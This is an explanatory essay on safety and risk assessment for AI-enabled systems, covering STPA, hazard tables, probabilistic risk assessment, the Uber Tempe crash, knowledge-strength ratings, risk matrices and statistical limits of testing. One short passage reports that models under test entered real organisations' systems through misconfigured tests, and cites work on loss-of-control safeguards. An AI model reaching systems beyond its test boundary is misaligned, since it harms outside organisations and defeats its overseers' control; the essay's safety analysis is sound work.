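System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the subject of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a program, a person, a company or a regulator, gives commands to something and receives feedback about it. STPA's developers wanted a method that could explain accidents in which every part worked, and the handbook describes several. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries and switched off their engines, the ferries' movement triggered the device. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars.

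The method has four steps:

1. Choose the losses and hazards to prevent.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback they get.
3. For each command, find the situations in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why someone might give, or fail to give, the command in those situations.

The training slides *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) list the kinds of causes the fourth step can reveal, including confused operators, flawed assumptions and missing requirements.

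On the ship, the officer on watch controls the speed. Her feedback comes from the view ahead, the radar and the alarm. The third step considers four ways in which a command such as "slow down" could be unsafe:

| Type | On the illustrative ship |
|---|---|
| The officer doesn't give the command | She keeps her speed when a kayak is ahead in fog and the alarm is silent |
| She gives it | She slows sharply while a larger ship is close behind |
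| She gives it too early, too late or out of order | She slows when the ship can no longer stop in time |
| She ends it too soon or continues it too long | She speeds up as soon as the alarm stops, with the kayak still ahead |

Each entry includes a situation because slowing down is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to look at what the controller believes about the thing she controls. In the case of the silent alarm, a competent officer would keep her speed because the silence leads her to believe that the water ahead is clear, and in good weather she is almost always right.

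Suppose the ship crosses 1,000 stretches of water, 100 of which have a small boat ahead, and there are no false alarms. Suppose also that the model detects 99% of boats in clear weather and 60% in fog. All these figures are illustrative. In clear weather, the alarm is silent on 901 stretches, and one of them has a boat. In fog, it is silent on 940 stretches, and 40 of them have a boat, or about one in 24. When the alarm is silent, a boat is therefore 38 times as likely to be ahead in fog as in clear weather, but the officer hears the same silence in both.

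Nothing has broken. The model performs as well as expected from its tests, the loudspeaker works, and the officer is doing what she learned to do over months of quiet sailing. But she gets no feedback about whether she can rely on the alarm's silence. The team might therefore require the display to show when visibility is too poor for the alarm to be reliable, in addition to the owner's order to slow down in fog. A visibility sensor can also be wrong, so it needs the same analysis.

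Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are describing their own method, and they give no figures for these comparisons but refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. They also concede in their handbook that control structures usually leave out purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how fire might spread between them. If the ship's camera and radar display share a power supply, a plain list of parts may reveal this sooner than a control structure would. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), about another AI tool that informs human operators, treats STPA as a complement to the traditional techniques, which seems the safer view.

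STPA also needs some adjustment when the controller is a trained model. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), STPA's steps correspond clearly to engineered parts, but analysts have to reinterpret them for systems that learn how to act by trial and error (reinforcement learning). This would matter a great deal if the owner let a trained model steer the ship, but it matters less while an officer gives the orders.

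### Khlaaf's table of hazards

Khlaaf wrote her paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, when GPT-3 was still a leading example of a general-purpose model. She complained that AI developers had borrowed methods for analysing hardware parts or cyberattacks when they needed methods for whole systems. She therefore built on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety.

She adds the operational design domain, the term in automated driving for a system's operating conditions. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess it without a description of these conditions, so each intended use needs its own assessment, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than flying machines in general.

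Her description has five categories:

- the application, such as transport or health
- the people involved, from users to those who label the training data
- the "vector", meaning the part or route through which the harm arises, such as a sensor or the training data
- protected characteristics, such as age, race or disability
- assets, such as data, equipment and staff

Assessors record each hazard in a table with a column for every category, and must consider each column even if it seems irrelevant. They rate the hazard's severity and frequency, propose remedies, and then rate it again.

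One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data included too few examples of darker skin. Another is a worker who suffers lasting distress from the hateful material she labels. A conventional analysis could easily miss the harm to her, since she never uses the finished system and it may work well.

The columns can help a team find risks even on a ship, where protected characteristics may seem irrelevant to detecting boats. For example, "age" might make someone think of children and realise that sailing schools put them in very small dinghies, which are harder to detect. The model could then protect adults better than children without anyone intending it.

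The main weakness is the number of combinations. Khlaaf's broad headings alone cover eight kinds of people, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of assets, which makes 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations for a single application. Nobody will consider them all carefully, so the team must still use its judgement to choose which ones to examine. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods to future work, although half of each hazard's rating depends on it. She gives example entries but reports no trial of whether teams find more hazards with the table than without it.

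### Searching by aspect and by pathway

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core and how likely each one is. The traditional version often combines the known failure rates of separate parts. Modern AI models don't divide into such parts, so the adapted version divides the problem by four kinds of "aspects" of the system: its capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act) and the impact domains where people or nature could suffer harm.

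Assessors then examine each aspect in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they suppose that one aspect reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. For example, the ship's model can currently only sound an alarm. If the owner connected it to the autopilot, giving it greater affordances, the same model with the same errors could cause a new kind of accident by turning the ship into the path of another vessel.

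Wisakanto and colleagues also distinguish harm through incompetence from harm through competence. A missed kayak is an example of incompetence, while a camera that reliably picks out individuals on the quay, when nobody there wanted it to, is an example of competence. They expect competence to cause the greater harms in advanced AI, and think it is harder to assess because familiar measures such as accuracy only count failures. The two can combine. The ship's model might do so well all summer that the owner cuts the number of people on watch, leaving fewer people to catch its mistakes in the autumn fog.

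The third technique looks for such interactions between aspects.

Finally, assessors trace causal pathways in both directions. They might work forwards from an affordance and find that the camera stores pictures, the owner keeps them for retraining, a thief copies them, and someone then learns where a person was on a particular evening. They might also work backwards from a kayaker's death to a collision, a ship at full speed in fog, and a timetable with penalties for late arrival, which they would not have found by inspecting the model.

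Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer breadth to depth, accepting "a mediocre answer to the right question". That makes sense for general-purpose AI, where the worst risks may be unlike anything the developers have tested. For a single-purpose lookout, working through much of their taxonomy, which includes knowledge of cybersecurity and human psychology, would waste the team's time. It would still be worth spending an afternoon on the four headings and the backward search.

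### Two tests that needed their own risk analysis

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 45 mph. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its braking could no longer prevent one. By design, the system did not use emergency braking just to make an unavoidable crash less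 severe. It left that to the operator, who was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It cited two other factors, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

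Two risks had received too little attention. One was that people cross roads away from crossings. Fortune (2019) reported on documents showing that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The other was that people who supervise a machine stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls a typical effect of automation. Uber relied on the operator as a safeguard without adequately examining how that safeguard could fail. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

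An FMEA of the car's parts would not have helped much, since investigators found no mechanical fault that contributed to the crash. An STPA would have required analysts to ask when a missing "brake" command leads to a collision, and why the operator might not give one. It is unclear whether Uber would have acted on the answers.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators before they test automated vehicles. Such a plan addresses the harm that testing itself can cause, regardless of what the finished product may do.

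AI companies have since had the same problem. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had entered real organisations' systems because the tests were misconfigured. A developer who considers only what a test will reveal about a model has drawn the boundary too narrowly. It also needs to include the testers, their equipment, its connections to the outside world and the monitoring used to decide when to stop. The organisations at the other end of those connections are stakeholders, even if they don't know about the test.

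Khlaaf distinguishes security, which concerns how the outside world could harm a system, from safety, which concerns how the system could harm the outside world. For example, a test laboratory can be well protected against intruders and still let something harmful out.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI, and includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities of the deployed model. This is hard to do during a test, because many tests are meant to find out what the model can do. The testers therefore have to plan for a more capable model than they expect. The equivalent in a sea trial of the ship's alarm would be to use an empty kayak before anyone paddles in front of the ship.

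### Risks that nobody has thought of

One objection to all these procedures is that they cannot find a risk nobody has imagined. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, but it can only do so by prompting somebody to think of them. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm.

The objection is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish risks that nobody understands from "unknown knowns", which people understand but the assessors have overlooked. The jaywalkers in the Uber case seem to belong to the second group, since anyone who had driven through Tempe could have mentioned them.

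A team can find more of these overlooked risks by using several methods, since each starts from a different place. FMEA led to the dead loudspeaker, HAZOP to the gulls and STPA to the misleading silence. Outsiders help for the same reason, as long as they have something to examine. Arizona had an oversight committee for self-driving vehicles, but it met only twice. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that investigators learned that neither the committee nor two state departments had collected any information to monitor the companies' safety.

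Incident records are another source of risks. IEEE Spectrum reports that the fatal collision was far from the first crash involving Uber's 40 self-driving cars in Tempe. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest consulting public collections of AI risks and incidents, and borrowing from fields such as cybersecurity that have long catalogued their hazards. But records contain only what somebody noticed. If the ship passes five metres from a kayak that neither the alarm nor the crew detects, the log will not include the near miss.

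Comparing independent lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards a team has missed. Suppose one group finds 20 hazards on the ship and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's hazards, so perhaps it finds about half of all hazards. If so, its 15 are half of a total of about 30, and the two groups together have found 25 of them. This estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training overlook similar things, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would. If only three hazards were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 100, which would suggest that many hazards remain to be found.

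For the risks that remain, the team can add safeguards that don't depend on knowing the cause. Leveson and Thomas recommend constraints that specify what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin in estimates of risk. The Volvo's automatic braking was a safeguard of this kind. On the ship, an order to slow down whenever the officer can't see far ahead protects the kayaker whether the cause is fog, smoke, a dirty window or something nobody on the team has considered. It also makes the ship late, so the owner will want to know which risks justify the delay. Some surprises will come only after the ship has sailed, so someone has to keep watching for them.

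## Ranking risks when knowledge is weak

By now the ship's team may have dozens of hazards on its list and enough money to study only a few. The usual way to rank them is to multiply the probability of each accident by the loss it would cause, which gives an expected loss. Here are two of the ship's risks, with illustrative figures:

| Risk | Probability per voyage | Loss | Expected loss per voyage |
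|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a buoy in clear weather | 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Collision with a small craft in fog | 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | $200 |

On these figures, the buoy ranks first. The $500 is close to a measurement because the owner has years of repair bills for damage from buoys. But the $200 for the fog collision is mostly guesswork. If the team can't rule out a probability of 1 in 1,000 for that collision, its expected loss could be as high as $20,000, or 40 times the figure for the buoy, and it would rank first instead.

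A much smaller error would be enough to reverse the ranking. The two risks tie if the probability of the fog collision is 1 in 40,000, since $20 million divided by 40,000 is $500. The fog collision therefore outranks the buoy if its true probability is more than 2.5 times the team's estimate, and nobody on the team has ever seen this kind of accident.

Two equal probabilities can rest on different amounts of knowledge. Someone might give a probability of one half to heads on a coin they have tossed 10,000 times, and also to one stranger beating another at chess. Learning that one of the strangers is a grandmaster would change the chess probability, but hardly anything they could learn about the coin would change the probability of heads.

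The team should therefore study the fog collision first, because another month studying the buoy would only confirm a figure near $500. The team may still address the buoy risk first, because it already understands that risk well enough to act and better fenders may be cheap.

### Aven's description of risk

Terje Aven, a professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has developed a way of describing risk that keeps the knowledge in view. DNV's *Uncertainty and climate risk* credits him with the formula Risk = (C,U), which is DNV's own definition of risk in symbols: consequences (C) and the uncertainty about them (U). To describe a particular risk, an assessor then has to supply three things, which Aven writes as (C′, Q, K):

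- C′ is the set of consequences that the assessor has specified, such as a collision with a small craft and the deaths it causes.
- Q is a measure of the uncertainty about them. This is often a probability, but it can be an interval or a word such as "unlikely".
- K is the knowledge behind that measure.

C′ has a prime mark because what actually happens may not be on the assessor's list. Aven says in a University of Stavanger podcast that there is a gap between the concept of risk and anyone's ability to measure or describe it, and that surprises are a main part of that gap.

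*Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (Flage and Aven, 2009) treats a probability as an expression of the assessor's uncertainty, given what the assessor knows. On this view, a probability of 1 in 100,000 isn't a property of the ship the way its length is. Two assessors with different knowledge can give different probabilities for the same voyage without either having made a mistake, so a reader needs the assessor's background knowledge (K) to interpret the probability (Q).

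In practice, this adds two questions to an assessment. Slides by Aven on risk management list the three traditional questions: what can go wrong, what the consequences would be and how likely they are. The two new questions are what knowledge supports the judgement of likelihood and how strong that knowledge is.

### Four conditions for strong knowledge

Flage and Aven proposed a simple test. Knowledge is strong if all four of these conditions hold:

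- People understand the phenomena well, and their models predict with the required accuracy.
- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- Much reliable data is available.
- Experts broadly agree.

It is weak if one or more of the opposites hold: nobody understands the phenomena well or the models predict poorly, the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data is missing or unreliable, or experts disagree. Cases in between are moderate. The 2009 paper used these conditions to rate uncertainty as minor, moderate or significant, and Aven was using them to rate strength of knowledge by 2013. (Teams can apply an adapted version to the claims in an assurance case.)

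The buoy risk passes easily. The fog collision risk fails on data because the team has only 100 test images from fog and no record of how crews respond to this alarm over several months. It also fails on agreement because the team's engineer and its human factors specialist gave very different estimates of how often the crew would miss a kayak.

Agreement is the easiest condition to meet for the wrong reason, because people with similar training tend to share blind spots. BfR's *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, a set of slides from Germany's risk assessment institute, specifies agreement among experts from different "schools". Aven's slides add a fifth condition, that someone has examined the knowledge thoroughly. Without it, a team could meet the other four only because nobody had looked for problems.

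The test can also produce conflicting ratings. Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, describe a case with reasonable assumptions and broad agreement, but no data and a poor model. One assessor could call the knowledge weak because two of the conditions for weak knowledge hold. Another could call it moderate because the case lies between the extremes. Flage and Aven responded by rating each of the four aspects separately and using the worst as the overall rating.

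This removes the ambiguity but, oddly, means that an extra check can lower the rating. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that if an analyst has excellent data, sound assumptions and agreement among experts, and uses no model, her knowledge counts as strong, but if she then adds a crude model as a check, it counts as weak. A team can avoid this by rating only the knowledge that its conclusion depends on.

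### Testing the assumptions

A rating of "weak" shows that something is missing, but not which part to investigate. Aven proposed finding that part by assessing the risk that assumptions turn out to be wrong. The DNV article divides the method into three questions: how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision, how wrong it could plausibly be and what would result, and how strong the knowledge behind those answers is.

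For the fog collision, the answer to the first question is a factor of 2.5. To answer the second, the team has to examine the assumptions behind the estimate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose it is the product of three assumptions: a small craft is in the ship's path in fog on 1 voyage in 4,000, the model misses 40% of such craft, and the crew miss 10% of those the model misses. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative.

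| Assumption | Deviation the team can't exclude | How likely is it? | Expected loss if only this is wrong | Knowledge behind these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small craft in the path on 1 voyage in 4,000 | 1 in 400 | Quite likely: a kayak club trains where the charts show nobody | $2,000 | Weak: nobody has counted the boats |
| Model misses 40% | 50% | Possible | $250 | Weak: 100 images, perhaps from one morning |
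| Crew miss 10% of the rest | 70% | Quite likely after some quiet months | $1,400 | Weak: nobody has watched crews use the alarm for long |

If all three assumptions are wrong, the probability is about 1 in 1,140, so the team can't exclude a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

Each assumption rests on weak knowledge, but they don't matter equally. An error in the number of small craft or in the crew's behaviour could reverse the ranking by itself. Even if the model missed every small craft in fog, the expected loss would rise only to $500, the same as for the buoy, so an error in the detection rate alone could not reverse it. The team should start by asking the kayak club where it paddles and by watching how crews behave when the alarm is silent, whereas a team of engineers would probably have started by collecting more foggy images.

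The order of work can change as results come in. If the first two studies confirm the bad news, the expected loss will already be $14,000, and a miss rate of 50% instead of 40% will add $3,500. It would then be worth collecting more foggy images.

The method only tests assumptions that someone has written down, and many are tacit. For example, the multiplication assumes that the crew's 10% comes from fog and not from drills in clear weather. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes a method in which scientists and stakeholders review assumptions together. This brings up important assumptions as well as politically controversial ones, but PBL warns that the results can depend on how many people take part, their backgrounds and how the facilitator runs the session.

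### What a trained model adds

Even a careful team will struggle to meet the four conditions when a system depends on machine learning. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that an AI system has many sources of uncertainty and that these are entangled with each other. Four of them matter most for the ship:

- **Incomplete specification.** Nobody can write down what the model should do in every situation at sea. A floating log may or may not count as an obstacle, and the engineers may never have decided. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified.
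- **Unrepresentative data.** The training and test images may not resemble the water where the ship sails.
- **Opaque models.** Engineers can't predict reliably how a neural network will generalise from its examples, and it may respond very differently to a slightly altered image.
- **Changed conditions.** A new marina opens, or paddleboards become popular, and the ship meets things that nobody considered during design.

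Sensors add to these. Lens flare can distort a camera's picture, and on roads, manhole covers can produce false radar reflections.

The sources of uncertainty are hard to separate because they interact. If a model misses kayaks, its training data may have included too few of them, or it may have generalised badly from plenty of examples, and a single test score can't show which. Rueß and Burton remark that doubts about the data and doubts about the training combine "in a, well, uncertain manner". They also say that their paper is speculative in places, and many of its claims still need evidence.

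Simon Burton, who co-wrote it, has since worked on how this affects assurance. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, uses his and a co-author's idea of assurance uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how confident anyone can be that a claim is true. The paper restates this as a form of residual risk, so a gap in the evidence about the ship's model would count as part of the risk that remains.

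In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 symposium on safety-critical systems, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look at what causes the uncertainty in such arguments. They propose extending conventional safety methods, and say that a combination of extensions "may go some way" towards closing the gaps. This modest claim suggests that teams will be working with weak knowledge for some time.

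### Asking experts

Where data is missing, the team has to rely on people's estimates. Cooke (2007) describes structured expert judgement as an attempt to subject such estimates to transparent rules, so that decision-makers can treat them as scientific data.

One way to do this is to ask experts for ranges and test how accurate those ranges are. The ship's team might ask each expert for a range that they are 90% sure contains the share of small craft a crew would miss in fog. It would mix in questions whose answers it already knows, such as how often crews missed a target in past simulator exercises. If an expert's judgement is sound, their ranges should contain the answer to about nine in ten of these test questions. If a navigator's ranges contain only four in ten, they are too narrow, and the team should widen her range for the fog question, however senior she is.

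Cooke doesn't think such a method should aim for agreement. He argues that experts who face real uncertainty will typically disagree, and that agreement eventually comes from the scientific method. This is a problem for a test that counts agreement as a sign of strong knowledge, because a chair who pressed for consensus could improve the rating without anyone learning anything. The team can reduce the problem by rating agreement using the estimates people gave before they talked.

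Experts' rankings can also hide how much the experts knew. Denmark's emergency management agency publishes a national risk profile every three to four years and recommends it to other organisations as a starting point for their planning. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, found that the 2022 edition does not rate the strength of knowledge behind each threat. The experts could draw on many recent events for storms and animal diseases, but had to speculate more about solar storms, terrorism and nuclear accidents, for which the examples go back as far as a solar flare in 1859. Taarup concludes that the profile may give some threats too much weight and others too little. Because he relied on a close reading of the document, he can show that the ratings are missing, but not that any particular threat is ranked wrongly.

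### Risk matrices

Many companies present their results in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and a score or colour in each cell. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) notes that many industries widely use these matrices even though researchers have found serious problems with them.

The ship example shows two of these problems. Suppose each step in likelihood is a factor of ten, so that 1 in 100 scores 4 and 1 in 100,000 scores 1, and suppose contact with a buoy scores 2 for severity and a collision scores 5. The buoy contact then scores 4 × 2 = 8 and the fog collision scores 1 × 5 = 5. The grid doesn't show that the collision would score 15 if its probability were 1 in 1,000. It also compresses differences in severity, since the collision would cost 400 times as much as the buoy contact but its severity score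 is only 2.5 times as high.

Compression can rank a nuisance above a more serious risk. In an aviation example from an article by the information company Wolters Kluwer, a nuisance that is likely to happen many times scores 10, while a possible event with serious injuries scores 9. The article also cites research in which 75% of probability ratings were 2, 3 or 4, so a five-row grid was in effect a three-row grid.

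Aven (2017) argues in *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* that risk matrices should take more account of knowledge. He and others had earlier suggested moving a risk up a category, for example from low to medium, if the knowledge behind it is moderate or weak. Goerlandt and Reniers object that this would move almost every risk up. Rating four aspects of knowledge on three levels gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. If the worst rating decides, one combination is strong overall, 15 are moderate and 65 are weak (Goerlandt and Reniers give 16 and 64, a small slip). So 80 of the 81 combinations would move a risk up a category.

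That count overstates the problem, because real risks aren't spread evenly over the combinations. Most of the owner's familiar risks may fall into the one combination with strong knowledge. But their complaint is fairer for AI components, because knowledge about most of them will be rated weak. They also point out, more persuasively, that a medium risk with weak knowledge would get the same category as a high risk with strong knowledge. The matrix would no longer distinguish a risk that probably needs study from one that probably needs a remedy. Printing the score and the strength of knowledge side by side would be safer.

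### The dispute over numbers

Some critics think that assigning probabilities is itself a problem. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025), in *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that people often deploy AI where nobody can meaningfully quantify the uncertainty. People know the possible outcomes of rolling a fair die and the probability of each, but under what the paper calls severe uncertainty, they may know the outcomes without knowing the probabilities.

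The main example is general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. To estimate the risk from such a system, an assessor would need to know what harm it could cause, how many people it could reach and how vulnerable they are. All three are hard to determine because people can use the system in so many ways. For example, anyone can foresee that someone will use it to write malicious software, but it is much less clear how to assign a probability to this before the system is in wide use.

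This argument is persuasive for a new chatbot, but less so for the ship. Zanotti and colleagues accept that an estimate may be possible for some systems in controlled settings. The sea isn't a controlled setting, but the lookout has only one task, and people can count kayaks. Part of their argument depends on the technology being new. Systems in wide use leave records of misuse, though a new model may be able to do things those records don't cover.

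*A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk* (Aven, 2010) reports that Stirling goes further and calls risk assessment "irrational" and "unscientific" where strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is missing. In the podcast, Aven answers that nobody can spend enormous resources on everything, so people have to rank risks somehow. He thinks numbers can still help if everyone understands what they express, but he doesn't insist on them. An assessor can give an interval or use words, as long as the likelihood and the evidence for it appear together. For the ship, an assessor might write: "A collision with a small craft in fog is unlikely, less than about 1 in 1,000 per voyage in our judgement. The evidence is weak, because nobody has counted small craft in fog or watched crews use the alarm for long."

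Advocates of probabilistic assessment reply that other people can check an explicit estimate. "Unlikely" could mean 1 in 10 to the owner and 1 in 10,000 to the kayaker, and neither would notice the difference. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers often make yes-or-no claims, such as that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". Anyone who accepts such a claim is still making a judgement about likelihood, but without showing it to others.

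A team can also use numbers to express some of its doubt about other numbers. Suppose the team thinks the probability of the fog collision is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, and gives the higher figure a 5% chance of being right. The expected loss is then 0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,190, more than twice that of the buoy. The fog would still rank first if the 5% were changed to 2% or 10%. The buoy stays first only if the team is more than about 98.5% sure of the lower figure.

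A critic can fairly ask where the 5% came from, because somebody made it up. Experience can't check the final figure very well either. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per voyage, a ship that makes 1,000 voyages a year would average one such collision a century, which is too long to wait. But the team can check the inputs within months by counting boats and watching crews. DNV's article warns that precise figures mislead when the assumptions behind them are unfounded, so the team should publish the inputs along with the result, and round the result heavily.

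### Choosing what not to study

Nearly all knowledge about an AI component is weak by Flage and Aven's test. If weak knowledge alone justified a study, the team would study nearly everything and the ship would never sail. A specialist who wanted a larger budget would also have a reason to call the knowledge in her own field weak. Aven, who has argued for years for more attention to uncertainty, warns in the podcast that too much focus on surprises could make people so risk-averse that "nothing good would happen".

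Many gaps in knowledge don't matter. Nobody knows how long the alarm's loudspeaker will last in salt air, but suppose the crew test it every day and a new one costs $40. Even if it failed on every voyage, replacing it would cost less than a tenth of the expected loss from the buoy. The team can record this and go on to the next risk.

Other gaps matter, but no study can close them. According to DNV's article, spending resources to learn more about aleatory uncertainty, such as whether a kayak will cross the bow on a given evening, is a waste.

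Sometimes the decision is clear before the study is finished. Suppose, again for illustration, that an order to slow down in fog costs the owner an average of $150 per voyage and prevents nine in ten collisions with small craft. It saves $180 per voyage if the probability is 1 in 100,000, and $18,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. The order is worth giving either way. An owner who delayed it until the team knew more would be using uncertainty as an excuse, as DNV's article says people have done with climate models.

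The study would still be useful for a more expensive choice, such as whether to put a second person on watch at $1,000 per voyage, which would be well worth the money at only one end of the range. (Whether money is the right measure when a kayaker could die is a question about which risks are tolerable.) For each study, the team should therefore name the decision it could change and the result that would change it. If nobody can name such a decision, the team should spend the money on counting kayaks instead.

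## Deciding what evidence is enough

The ship's team has chosen to study how often its crew miss small boats, and now has to decide how many encounters to watch. With luck it will see no misses, so it needs a way to infer how often the crew might miss a boat from a run of successes.

### Testing without failures

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of occasions, and one outcome doesn't affect the next. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, the team asks how high the failure rate would have to be for a clean run to happen only 5% of the time:

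(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, people who monitor medicines use it to put an upper bound on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also works for subgroups of patients.

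On the illustrative ship, a miss is an encounter in which neither the alarm nor the crew notices a small boat ahead. If the ship has 3,000 encounters without a miss, the bound is 3/3,000, so the team can claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. But if only 30 of those encounters were in fog, the bound for that subgroup depends on those 30 alone. The exact formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A ship that meets half its boats in fog could therefore miss nearly 5% of all boats. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in fog, the team would need about 3,000 foggy encounters without a miss.

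The team can still learn something from the 30 encounters. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the model misses 40% of boats in fog. An alert crew overlook one in ten of the boats the model misses, so 4% of all boats in fog go unnoticed. A crew who trust the alarm too much overlook seven in ten, so 28% go unnoticed. The alert crew would get through 30 foggy encounters with no boat going unnoticed 29% of the time, and the complacent crew about once in 19,000 attempts. Such a result would all but rule out complacency, provided that the crew behave on trial as they do in service, which they probably won't with an observer on the bridge.

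The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 30 encounters came from three foggy mornings, and all the encounters on any one morning were certain to turn out the same way, the team would have only three independent trials, and the bound would be 63%.

The team also cannot keep restarting the count after each miss, without changing the system, until it gets a clean run of 3,000. A ship that misses 1 boat in 1,000 has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so it will more likely than not succeed within 14 attempts. The team should fix the number of trials in advance and count every miss. A single miss raises the number of trials needed for the same claim from about 3,000 to about 4,700. If the team retrains the model after a miss, it has a different system, and the old successes may no longer apply.

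Somebody also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm whenever a trial reports none. The ship's log leaves out boats that nobody saw, so the team could send out test boats with satellite trackers and compare their tracks with the log.

The log also needs to record how the software failed, not just when. Four failures in 50,000 decisions, for example, could be four false alarms or four missed hazards. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

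They also point out that an intervention changes the evidence. If a car brakes or a ship turns after an alarm, and no accident follows, that doesn't show the intervention was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the result depends on the simulation they use.

### Harms too rare to test for

A claim of 1 in 1,000 is modest compared with the far lower failure rates that critical systems need. Software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish those lower rates. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) uses a simple form of the argument. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, its chance of running another n hours without failing is only about one half.

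One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally likely at the start. After n hours without a failure, the chance of surviving t more hours is then n/(n + t), which is one half when t equals n.

For commercial aircraft, catastrophic failures must happen less than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

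Cars are a less extreme example. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, which matches their figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

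The distance no longer looks impossible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But *Data*, an article in the Tucson press, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of one of its driverless cars, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths that no driver could have prevented, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The software has also changed over the years, and a national average is a poor benchmark for city streets.

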